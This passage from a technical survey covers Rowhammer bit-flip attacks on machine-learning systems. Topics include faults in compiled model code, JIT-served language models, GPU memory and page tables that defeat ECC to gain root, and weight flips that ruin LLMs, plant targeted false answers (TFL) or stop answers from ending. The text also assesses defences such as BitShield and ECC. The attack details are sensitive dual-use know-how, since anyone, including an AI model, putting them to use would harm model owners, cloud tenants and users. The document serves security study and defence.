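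- Tol and colleagues tried heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. After the attack, the maps for four sample images all centred on the trigger, so a filter could use them to reject such images. But the clean network's map also shifted to the trigger when it covered an important part of the object, so the filter would sometimes raise false alarms.

Monitoring a live network's accuracy class by class might work better against ROBBIN. ROBBIN's search limits the loss of overall accuracy but not the loss in any one class, so some classes may lose much more than the average. Roy and colleagues leave testing this defense to future work.

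## Bit flips in compiled models

Rowhammer can flip bits in a program's instructions as well as in a model's weights, because a memory chip stores both as charge in the same kind of cell. Researchers mostly attacked weights, partly because frameworks such as PyTorch run models through a large program whose memory layout is hard to predict. But developers increasingly compile models into self-contained programs. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) showed that flipping one bit in such a program's instructions can ruin the model without changing any weights.

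### How a network's structure becomes code

A framework stores a network's structure, such as the order and size of its layers, as data. It reads this data as it runs and calls a general library routine for each step. A deep-learning compiler instead translates a trained model in advance into machine instructions for one type of processor, merging neighbouring steps where it can. The resulting executable runs without the framework. Details that the framework would keep as data, such as how many times a loop repeats or where a layer stores its output, become part of the instructions.

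Suppose the compiler turns a nine-weight edge filter into a loop over three rows of weights. The instruction that ends the loop contains the number 3, or 11 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 01, so the program stops after the top row, whose weights are −1, −2 and −1. It now returns −4 instead of 0 for a uniformly bright patch, and 0 instead of 4 for an edge. Changing one weight in the bottom row from 2 to −2 would give the same wrong answers, but flipping the bit in the instruction leaves all nine weights correct.

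### Bits that matter whatever the weights

Chen and colleagues studied 16 executables produced by two compilers, Amazon's TVM and Meta's Glow. The models were four image classifiers, low-precision versions of three of them, and a network that generates images of handwritten digits. They flipped the bits of each program's code one at a time and ran the model after each flip. For the classifiers, they called a bit vulnerable if flipping it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing without crashing the program.

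| Classifier for CIFAR-10 | Compiler | Code bits | Vulnerable bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | TVM | 311,808 | 8,091 | 2.59% |
| ResNet-50 | Glow | 414,600 | 10,296 | 2.48% |
| ResNet-50, low precision | TVM | 728,712 | 15,846 | 2.17% |
| DenseNet-121 | TVM | 1,317,424 | 35,109 | 2.66% |
| DenseNet-121, low precision | TVM | 2,666,280 | 13,944 | 0.52% |

The average executable had nearly 17,000 vulnerable bits. Low-precision weights limit how much a flip can change a weight, but they don't protect the code. They even make the code longer, because the program has to convert numbers between formats.

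General-purpose code seems much less fragile than compiled models. *ObfusBFA* reports a test that reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a mathematics library, while ResNet-50 was using it. Only 85 reversals lowered accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. This is probably because a library contains many routines that a given model never calls, while a compiled model contains little besides the model itself. But *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single flip in shared library code could ruin the output of whichever model was running.

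To find out why single flips did so much damage, Chen and colleagues examined 60 of them by hand in the smallest classifier. One flip changed a test so that every thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel with others) exited as if it had no work to do. Another shifted by two bytes the location where the program stored its results, so the program later read half of one number joined to half of the next and got about 169 million instead of 0.69.

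Faults like these depend little on the weights, so many of the same bits are vulnerable in every model with the same structure. An attacker who knows the structure and the compiler can therefore search for them without the victim's weights, training data or files. Chen and colleagues trained ten substitute networks on random noise with arbitrary labels, compiled them, and looked for bits that ruined all ten when flipped. About 70% of these bits also ruined the victim, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random. The search took 41 hours per executable on average, but the results apply to every model with that structure. Some attacks on weights also work without knowing them, as CoarseHammer showed in 2026, but the code attack needs far fewer flips than most of these attacks.

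The group then used Rowhammer on a machine with an 8-gigabyte Samsung DDR4 module. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim and could send the model normal queries. After each flip, the attacker checked the model's answers and tried another bit if the answers had not changed. Across five attacks on each of nine executables, the attacker needed an average of 1.4 flips and never more than four. The first flip was enough in 71% of attacks, and none of the executables crashed. Accuracy fell from between 78.5% and 99.1% to between 9.6% and 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

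This is strong evidence that the attack works on real hardware, although the group tested only one memory module and only ten-class classifiers. As with DeepHammer, an owner would soon notice that the model had stopped working. In a follow-up survey of 13 executables, about 80% of the vulnerable bits, when flipped, made the model give the same answer to most inputs.

### Why the signature is still valid

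Signing the executable does not protect against this attack. The operating system checks the signature when it loads the code, and the bit flips later, in the copy in memory.

Neither write protection on code pages nor Microsoft's hypervisor-based protection stops the flip, because Rowhammer changes bits without writing to the victim's row. Rechecking the signed file does not help either, because the file on disk has not changed. A defender has to check the bytes in memory, and check them again after every opportunity to flip one.

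Randomising memory addresses does not hide the target because, according to *ObfusBFA*, it moves the program each time the program starts but leaves the contents in the same order.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) is also poorly suited to stopping these attacks, because it isn't designed to handle hardware faults. Many of the harmful flips only make the program take a permitted branch at the wrong time or calculate a wrong data address. CFI might catch a flip that would cause an illegal jump, but an attacker can also try to flip bits in the instructions that perform CFI's checks.

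Defences that guard only the weights miss the attack because it leaves the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues reviewed five defences against earlier bit-flip attacks and concluded that none would stop theirs. Some verify a fingerprint of the weights, which would still match. Others make the weights less sensitive to flips, which does not help when the attack makes a loop end too early.

### BitShield

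One defense is to compute a checksum of the code in memory and compare it with the correct value. An attacker may be able to disable this check with one more flip, because the comparison is itself a few instructions in the same program. In one example, a flip turned a harmless instruction into one that exits the function early, so the program never reached the comparison.

Many of the same researchers designed a defence to address this problem. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) modifies TVM to add two connected checks to each model it compiles.

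The first is an ordinary checksum comparison before every layer. If the code has changed, the program deliberately crashes. The checksum is fast and was not designed to resist forgery, but any single flipped bit changes it.

The other check looks at how the network reaches its answer. For each input, BitShield compares the network's answer with a uniform guess, in which every class is equally likely. It calculates the gradient of the difference, which shows how the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the answer into a guess. BitShield takes the range of gradient sizes seen on training data and extends each end by 30% of its distance from the average. If the sizes run from 2 to 10 with an average of 4, BitShield accepts anything from 1.4 to 11.8. It raises an alarm if the size falls outside these limits, whether the cause is a changed weight or a changed instruction.

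BitShield links the two checks so that an attacker can't simply skip the first. The compiler scrambles some numbers that the gradient check needs, using the correct checksum as a key. The running program unscrambles them with the checksum it has just computed. The scrambling uses XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. For example, take the number 5 (0101) and the checksum 1100:

| Code in memory | Scrambled number | Checksum computed | Unscrambled number |
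|---|---|---|---|
| genuine | 1001 | 1100 | 0101, or 5 |
| altered | 1001 | 0110 | 1111, or 15 |

If an attacker alters the code, the gradient check works with wrong numbers and will probably raise an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to repair many scrambled numbers spread through the program instead of disabling one comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield by simulating faults in ten executables, using flip rates from a survey of 40 DDR4 modules. The simulated attackers knew the weights, the code and the defence. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without a crash or an alarm.

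| Outcome | 5,000 attacks on code | 2,500 attacks on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 |
| Gradient check raised an alarm | 1,254 | 2,225 |
| Checksum comparison stopped the program | 1,257 | 0 |
| Accuracy fell too little | 143 | 0 |
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 |

Chen and colleagues report that BitShield stopped 97.51% of attacks, including all those on code and 92.52% of those on weights. Only 63% of the attacks ended in an alarm or a deliberate crash. Most of the others failed because the attacker could not find bits that would do damage and escape detection. These failures were also due to BitShield, since the same attackers succeeded 98.75% of the time against unprotected executables. When attackers avoided most of the weights that the gradient check is sensitive to, the success rate of attacks on weights rose, but only to 15%.

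BitShield slowed the models by 2.47% on average. The largest slowdown was 8.22%, for a classifier with many classes. At the recommended setting, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images for the two models checked.

The main gap in BitShield's protection is low-precision models. *ObfusBFA* argues that BitShield can't protect them because its gradient check needs gradients they can't provide. Chen and colleagues didn't test BitShield on these models, although they had found thousands of vulnerable bits in the models' code. The checksum comparison should still work on them, but without the gradient check an attacker might disable it. BitShield also turns many bit flips in code into crashes, which helps an attacker who only wants to stop the service.

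*ObfusBFA* proposes a different defence: inserting dummy operations at random to move the vulnerable bits. An attacker who targets the old position then hits what is effectively a random bit. The defence covers weights, compiled models and shared libraries. It makes harmful flips less likely but does not detect them.

### Models compiled while they serve

Large language models usually run on GPUs, and many use just-in-time compilation, which compiles parts of the model while the software is running. PyTorch offers this through torch.compile, which the popular serving program vLLM uses by default. The GPU does the arithmetic, but the CPU selects which compiled version to use and sends the work to the GPU.

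In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the code that makes these decisions. This code belongs to PyTorch and its compiler, so the attacker needs to know which version the victim runs but nothing about the model. A flip in the code that submits work can keep calculations from reaching the GPU, so that the model produces gibberish. A flip in the code that looks for a usable compiled version can make the program reject a good one and compute the same answer much more slowly.

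The group first simulated the faults in PyTorch 2.9.1. They used an automated analysis to rank 36,861 conditional jumps and tested the top 20 for each of two effects, gibberish output and slower responses. Five jumps produced gibberish and ten at least doubled the response time in at least one of four language models. Five of those ten slowed all four models.

They then produced both effects with real Rowhammer flips on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory without error correction. Each attack flipped one bit in main memory and did not change the GPU's memory. The table shows how much the gibberish attack raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and how long one short request took before and after the slowdown attack.

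| Model | Increase in perplexity | Normal time | Time after slowdown attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 287 times | 0.85 s | 105.9 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.0 million times | 0.79 s | 76.5 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.2 million times | 0.73 s | 77.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14,000 times | 1.05 s | 107.3 s |

The slowdown attack left the model's output unchanged, so checking the answers would not detect it. Wang and colleagues call the attack stealthy, but operators will notice if a service suddenly takes a hundred times as long to answer. Finding the cause would be harder, because the weights, the answers and the files on disk are all correct. Some of the simulated flips only doubled the response time, which an operator might mistake for the effect of heavy traffic.

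The group also simulated the attack on a smaller model with LM-Fix, a defence that finds and repairs flipped weights. LM-Fix repaired all four weight flips in the test but did not stop the code attacks, in which one flip made the model 184 times slower. BitShield in its current form would not help either, because it protects only the executables it helped compile. Even an extended version could miss the slowdown, because the network reaches its answer by the same calculations.

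Wang and colleagues warn against checking only for illegal jumps. Common desktop and server processors encode "jump if less or equal" as 01111110 and "jump if greater" as 01111111. Flipping the last bit reverses the decision, but both routes were already in the program, so CFI accepts either one. They suggest repeating important tests in the code, checking code pages in memory and monitoring response times. They have not tested any of these defenses against the attack, and they note that an attacker may be able to flip bits in the checks as well.

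## Bit flips in GPU memory and the limits of error correction

DeepHammer and the other hardware attacks described above flipped bits in a computer's main memory. Large models usually keep their weights in a GPU's separate memory, and until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked there. Many of NVIDIA's workstation cards use GDDR6, a type of DRAM built for graphics, while its most powerful data-centre cards use stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

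GPU memory takes up to four times as long as main memory to answer a request, and the hardware refreshes it more often, so a single stream of requests cannot disturb a row enough to flip a bit. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues overcame this by sending requests from many of the GPU's parallel threads at once.

### One flip in a 16-bit weight

The group tested an RTX A6000 card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 and ECC switched off. They searched four memory banks and found eight cells they could flip, each in a different row. The attacker shares the card with the victim and relies on a popular memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests memory. The attacker can therefore free a piece of memory containing one of these cells just before the victim loads a model into it.

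The group tested the attack on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. They tried each flip 50 times per classifier, shifting the model's position in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. The table compares two of the flips.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | After a flip in a top exponent bit | After a flip in a lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
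| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. Reporting only the worst of 50 attempts exaggerates the danger very little, because eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the original accuracy on average. The position of the weak cell matters much more. The same attack did little harm to 32-bit models because none of the flips landed on the top exponent bit of a weight.

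These were real flips in GPU memory and, like DeepHammer's, they get past signature checks and control-flow integrity (CFI).

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to switch on ECC. The advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC would have repaired all eight flips, because no two were close together. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning tests by 3% to 10%. It also takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on this card, according to Lin and colleagues.

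### Page tables

In April 2026, three groups published attacks that used flips in GPU memory to take over the whole computer. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues also showed that the first result was not limited to one card. They tested 25 GPUs, found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable, and produced an average of 129 flips per bank. The second attack, GeForge, also caused 1,171 flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The third was GPUBreach, and all three attacks assumed that ECC was off.

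Some attacks targeted page tables instead of weights. A program on a GPU refers to memory by its own page numbers, and the GPU looks up each one in a page table to find the physical block of memory, or frame, that holds the page. These tables keep one user's program out of another's memory, but NVIDIA's driver stores them in the same GPU memory as users' data.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table contains frame number 5, or 0101 in binary. Flipping the first bit changes it to 1101, or 13. If frame 13 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table by writing to what looks like an ordinary data page. The attacker can then enter any frame number in the table, and so read or write anywhere in GPU memory without causing another flip.

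Page tables are non-control data, because a frame number determines which memory a program reaches but the program never jumps to it. The attacker's program runs its own unaltered code and makes only legal jumps, so CFI does not stop it. Marking pages read-only does not help after the flip, because the read-only mark is a bit in the same table.

Each entry also records whether the page is in GPU memory or in the computer's main memory. The attacker can change this field to make the GPU read and write main memory. A unit called the IOMMU is supposed to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory a device can access.

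| Attack | Works with the IOMMU on | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | no | read and write access to all GPU and main memory |
| GeForge | no | the same access, then root |
| GPUBreach | yes | read and write access to all GPU memory, then root |

*GeForge* lists GPU access to main memory as possible only without the IOMMU. With the IOMMU on, a GPU can reach only the areas of main memory that NVIDIA's driver has set aside for it, including one for messages from the card. *GPUBreach* describes how the driver read the number of pieces in a message from that area and copied that many without checking that they would fit. An altered number therefore made the driver write past the end of a buffer and over pointers that it used later. This let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel and become root.

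GPUBreach found dozens of places where the driver trusted data from the card in this way. NVIDIA could fix these by making the driver check each value, which would protect the host but not the memory on the GPU. GPUBreach also tested the host part of the attack on two other cards, but with simulated flips because Rowhammer had produced none on them.

Losing control of GPU memory is serious for a model's owner even if the host stays safe. The group read a language model's weights from the card. After taking control of the page table, they also used an ordinary write to change one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of the same five classifiers to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not reveal the cause, and users cannot normally inspect the library's code on the card.

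One suitable flip in a page table therefore makes possible even the large weight edits that previously required administrator access.

### Three flips that look like one

ECC would have stopped all of these attacks, because it repairs single flips and the attacks produced too few flips to overwhelm it. In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues produced enough flips on one card to defeat ECC (*GPUThor*).

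NVIDIA has not published the code its cards use, but a textbook example, the extended Hamming (8,4) code, shows how such a code can fail. It stores four data bits in a word of eight bits. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 hold check bits, which the hardware sets so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
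- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- The overall check covers all eight positions.

If a single bit in positions 1 to 7 flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. The overall check fails after an odd number of flips and passes after an even number. The decoder therefore treats a failed overall check as one flip and repairs it. If the overall check passes but another check fails, the decoder reports an error that it cannot repair.

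The table starts from a stored word of eight zeros.

| Positions flipped | Word in memory | Numbered checks that fail | Overall check | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00001000 | 1 and 4 | fails | flips position 5 and returns 00000000, which is correct |
| 1 and 2 | 11000000 | 1 and 2 | passes | reports an error |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 11010000 | 1, 2 and 4 | fails | flips position 7 and returns 11010010, which is wrong |

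In the last row, all three flips are in check bits, so the data is still 0000. The failed checks add up to 7, so the decoder flips position 7, which was correct, and this changes the data to 0001. The resulting word passes every check, and the program accepts it as valid.

Lin and colleagues also observed an A6000 GPU treating three bit flips in one block as a single correctable error and changing a fourth bit as the correction.

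The researchers infer from the pattern of errors that the card protects each 16 bytes of data with one check byte, which corrects any single flip and detects any two. This cannot be exactly right, because one check byte is too small to do both for that much data. Its eight bits can give 256 different results, and at most 128 of those can identify single flips if the code must also detect every pair. The data and check byte together contain 136 bits, and each would need its own result. Either some pairs of flips escape detection or the card uses a somewhat different scheme.

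### GPUThor

Earlier GPU attacks used most of their accesses on decoy rows to get past the memory's built-in countermeasure against Rowhammer. GPUThor needs fewer decoys, so it can access the rows that cause the flips about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The researchers tested four banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off, and ran GPUHammer's method on the same cards for comparison.

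| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

In total, the cards had 387 double flips, which ECC should detect but cannot repair, and two triple flips, which it may "repair" wrongly.

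Lin and colleagues say that GPUThor causes 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, but these figures compare GPUThor on an A5000 with earlier attacks on an A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte as the 758 they list for GDDRHammer. Hu and colleagues report around 2,000 for GDDRHammer, their own attack, which would reduce the ratio to less than 60. The increase is still large enough to matter, because with ECC off, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes to find a usable flip and take over a computer with an A6000, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

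The group could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. On the A6000, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks, or roughly one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported an earlier result of 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a single bank in a day.

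ECC still repaired nearly all the flips. With ECC off, only 106 of the A6000's 57,247 flips were in a pair within 16 bytes. But an attack on page tables may need only one uncorrected error in the right place.

On these cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, as in one study of cloud machines, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about five and a half hours a day. A card qualifies for replacement as defective after nine such errors in one bank, and the A6000 reached that number within 18 hours.

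Lin and colleagues also found two ways to become root with ECC on:

- The silent corruption changed a page table without stopping the attacker's program. The attacker could then continue as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on.
- After an uncorrectable error, programs on the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds and could still use the corrupted page table. This was long enough to take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off.

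Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in suitable places, and so was the silent corruption. The attacker needed about four days to find suitable cells and less than two minutes for the final stage.

These results come from one card with one user, so they do not show that the attack works against another tenant when ECC is on. The evidence for the more dangerous route comes from a single triple flip. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

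### Changing weights with ECC on

None of these groups has reported changing a model's weights with ECC enabled. GPUHammer changed weights with ECC disabled, and the attacks that succeeded with ECC enabled changed page tables.

Changing weights directly would be difficult. A double flip stops the card, so the attacker would need a triple flip, and with ECC on, the A6000 produced only one triple flip across four banks. Each weak cell must also start with the right value. If the three cells hold arbitrary data and each flips in only one direction, all three will have the right values about one time in eight. The decoder then changes a fourth bit, which the attacker can't choose. The four changed bits may fall in the check byte or in different weights, since a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights.

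Changing weights through a page table looks much easier, because attackers who control the table can write new weights as any program would. ECC does not block this, since the hardware calculates new check bits for every write and then treats the altered weight as valid data. The silent corruption on the A6000 gave the group enough access to do this, but they used it to take over the host instead.

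A defence for weights therefore has to protect page tables too. *GPUBreach* suggests keeping page tables physically apart from users' data, so that an attacker cannot easily hammer the rows next to them, and adding a cryptographic code to each entry, which would reveal a change even if it got past ECC. Keeping page tables apart would not protect weights from direct flips when ECC is off.

### HBM, GDDR7 and NVIDIA's current advice

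The two GPUHammer and GPUThor papers report no flips on several other cards, including some with GDDR6.

| Memory | Cards with no flips in these tests |
|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 laptop card, Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 |
| HBM3 and GDDR7 | none tested |

This is weak evidence that those cards are safe. In the GPUThor tests, the group searched only one gigabyte of memory per card, using a method designed around the countermeasure in the four vulnerable cards. The A6000 seemed fairly resistant before that method existed. Lin and colleagues also cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 for the A6000's GDDR6. Those tests used special equipment, and nobody in these studies has caused flips in HBM by running a program on a GPU.

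The Next Web says the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the researchers' list of tested cards includes none with that memory. HBM3 and GDDR7 have error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from the rest of the card. This makes an attack harder but does not rule one out, since the DDR5 chips that Phoenix attacked also had it.

The Next Web also cites a report that the attack could still gain root on A100 server cards. The paper claims only that the A100's ECC could let a triple flip through, although the card can limit crashes by confining an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. An attacker would first have to produce a triple flip, and neither group of tests produced any flips in HBM.

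Splitting a GPU into separate instances for different tenants, or using NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, should keep an attacker's data out of the victim's memory banks. *GPUBreach* lists the effect of either measure on its page-table attack as unknown.

NVIDIA's latest statement on these attacks is a security notice from 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarises its advice:

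- Switch on ECC and the IOMMU together.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and signs that the card is replacing faulty rows.
- Review who can share a GPU and what programs they can run.

OSG adds that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem. In July 2025, NVIDIA had said that enabling ECC mitigated the Rowhammer problem.

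The notice says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host, according to OSG. On the group's A6000, switching it on would have left the attacker with one usable error instead of 27. That error was the silent corruption, which still led to root through flaws in the driver, so the IOMMU greatly limits the attack but does not fully block it. Fixing those flaws would close that particular route.

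Monitoring corrected errors may give the earliest warning. GPUThor caused up to 1,501 flips an hour on the A6000 with ECC off, so an attacker searching for a rare triple flip would probably cause hundreds of corrected errors first. An operator could stop the program when the count starts to rise. Waiting is risky because the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent corruption does not trigger replacement of the faulty row.

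## Language models: changed weights and changed cache entries

Flipping a single bit can ruin a large language model, even though each of its billions of weights contributes less to an answer than a weight in a small image classifier. That smaller contribution suggests that a few flips should do little harm, and some early evidence supported this. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) cites a search that flipped 500 sign bits in a model with 1.8 billion weights. The model still scored 94% on a test of classifying short film reviews as positive or negative. Better searches have since found single bits that ruin much larger models.

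### One flip in 14 billion weights

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) ruined an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B by flipping three bits. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 67.3% to 0%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 12 to about 470,000. It took tens of millions of random flips to do similar damage. A 4-bit version of the same model needed 28 chosen flips. The most resistant model was BitNet, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. It needed 45,811 flips despite having less than a tenth as many weights as Llama 3 8B, so the number format mattered more than the size.

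The attack in *SBFA* needs only one bit flip. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. As in the 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of a typical weight can spread undefined results through the calculation and stop the program. Guo and colleagues therefore rejected any flip that would move a weight outside the range of values already present in its layer. This also prevents a scan for abnormally large weights from detecting the change.

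The table shows four sizes of the same model family in bfloat16. The last column shows how many of the 100 most promising single-bit flips pushed the score below the level of random guessing.

| Model | Weights | MMLU before | MMLU after one flip | Ruinous single flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 53% | 0% | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 69% | 0% | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 70% | 0% | 38 |
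| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 77% | 0% | 40 |

These scores come from only 100 questions and the best of three runs, but the drops are too large for that to matter. Larger models were no safer, and the search took only 18 minutes on one GPU for the largest. One bit flip also ruined bfloat16 models from the Llama and Gemma families. A single flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests when the search could change only 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when it could also change the more precise numbers that CoarseHammer attacks.

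Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a score of 0% means the model has stopped giving usable answers, which any user would notice. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that lowers a model's scores while keeping its text natural. With 50 bit flips, the attack reduced the scores of an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B to 4% on school mathematics problems and 8% on trivia questions. Users who can check the answers would still notice these errors, even though the text is fluent.

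*AttentionBreaker* and *SBFA* simulated their bit flips. On real memory, if one cell in 100 million were flippable and the attacker tested a gibibyte, having 40 ruinous bits to choose from instead of one would raise the chance of a match from about 0.26% to about 10%, provided the bits are at different positions.

### False answers to two questions

TFL, an attack that Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, makes a model give false answers to chosen questions while it continues to answer others. The attacker knows the exact weights, shares the victim's machine, and may flip at most 50 bits. In the main tests, the group changed only the output layer, which scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model could produce next.

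They chose two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. After the attack, the models answered the first with John Adams or William Henry Harrison and the second with Mount Chimborazo. The table shows the number of flips and the models' scores on three unrelated tests after the attack. Each cell lists the 8-bit result first, then the bfloat16 result.

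| Model | Flips | Reading comprehension | School mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13, 14 | 56%, 54% | 65%, 75% | 36%, 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4, 3 | 76%, 71% | 81%, 85% | 48%, 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7, 7 | 62%, 67% | 65%, 68% | 52%, 51% |

The attack needs few flips because the model already gave the false answers relatively high scores. The untouched Llama model gave "George" a score of 26.4 and "John" a score of 17.4 at the point where the president's name begins. Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so "George" was about 8,100 (e^9) times as likely as "John". The flips have to close this 9-point gap. The first token of the unrelated name "Sakiko" scored 10.25, about 16 points below "George".

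Tests on Qwen3-8B show that implausible answers need more flips and do more damage elsewhere.

| False answer | Flips | Trivia score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison | 1 | 49% |
| Sakiko | 8 | 33% |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 62% |
| Mount Anon (invented) | 14 | 36% |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 48% |
| Sakiko and Mount Anon | 32 | 32% |

Guo and colleagues say that the attack causes little or no loss on unrelated questions, but their tables don't include scores for the untouched models. Other results suggest that the loss on trivia is substantial. Qwen3-8B scored 48% after the attack on both questions and 62% when the attack changed only the answer about the mountain, so the untouched model probably scores at least 62%. An attack that used bit flips to weaken safety training left the same three 8-bit models with trivia scores of 61% to 71%, but this comparison is less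 certain because Guo and colleagues seem to have taken those scores from another paper. They also label one set of Qwen scores as 8-bit results in one place and as bfloat16 results in another.

TFL makes a similar change to Rank-One Model Editing, but uses a few flips and is less precise. Its search penalises flips that hurt the model on unrelated text or questions. When the group removed this penalty and searched the whole DeepSeek model, 50 flips reduced its trivia score to 3% but did not produce the false answers.

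The hardware evidence is thin. The group used Rowhammer on a PC with two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules and found about 5.5 million flippable bits. They also tested one 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. They don't report how often the complete attack succeeded. An 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, twice the memory of the DDR3 PC, so the scores almost certainly come from simulated flips. The group did not test GPU memory.

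As with other weight flips, neither a signature on the model file nor control-flow integrity (CFI) would detect the change. An owner who tests the running model on general questions might notice the lower trivia scores but would be unlikely to ask the two target questions. Protecting only the output layer does not stop the attack on Qwen3-8B, but it raises the number of flips needed from 4 to 17 in the 8-bit version and from 3 to 5 in bfloat16.

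### Answers that do not stop

An attacker may want to make a model expensive to use while its answers stay correct. Many services charge by the token. A model ends each answer with a special end marker, and if it fails to produce the marker, it continues until it reaches the service's length limit. In 2025, *BitHydra* described bit flips that lengthen answers and tested them on ten language models. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published the Groundhog attack, which targets mixture-of-experts models.

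A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Mixtral, for example, uses two of eight experts in each layer. Using only some of the experts saves computation, but it can concentrate a function in a few of them. Lin and colleagues found that certain experts were active much more often when the model produced the end marker. They flipped bits in the router so that it seldom selected those experts.

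The attacker is another tenant on the same GPU and knows the weights. The table shows the results of the broader version of the attack on a test of identifying a news story's topic. The length limit was 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Experts targeted | Answer length compared with normal | Accuracy before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 26 times | 83.8%, 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 2.3 times | 85.6%, 75.0% |
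| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 465 times | 81.0%, 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 6.6 times | 80.0%, 79.0% |

The DeepSeek figure is less impressive than it looks, because with a limit of 1,024 tokens, an answer can become 465 times longer only if it normally has one or two tokens. The model also stopped working properly and produced gibberish on some tests. The attack worked best on Mixtral, which kept most of its accuracy while writing far more. But Mixtral's summaries of conversations got worse as they became 30 times longer, and its answers to reading questions grew by only 48%.

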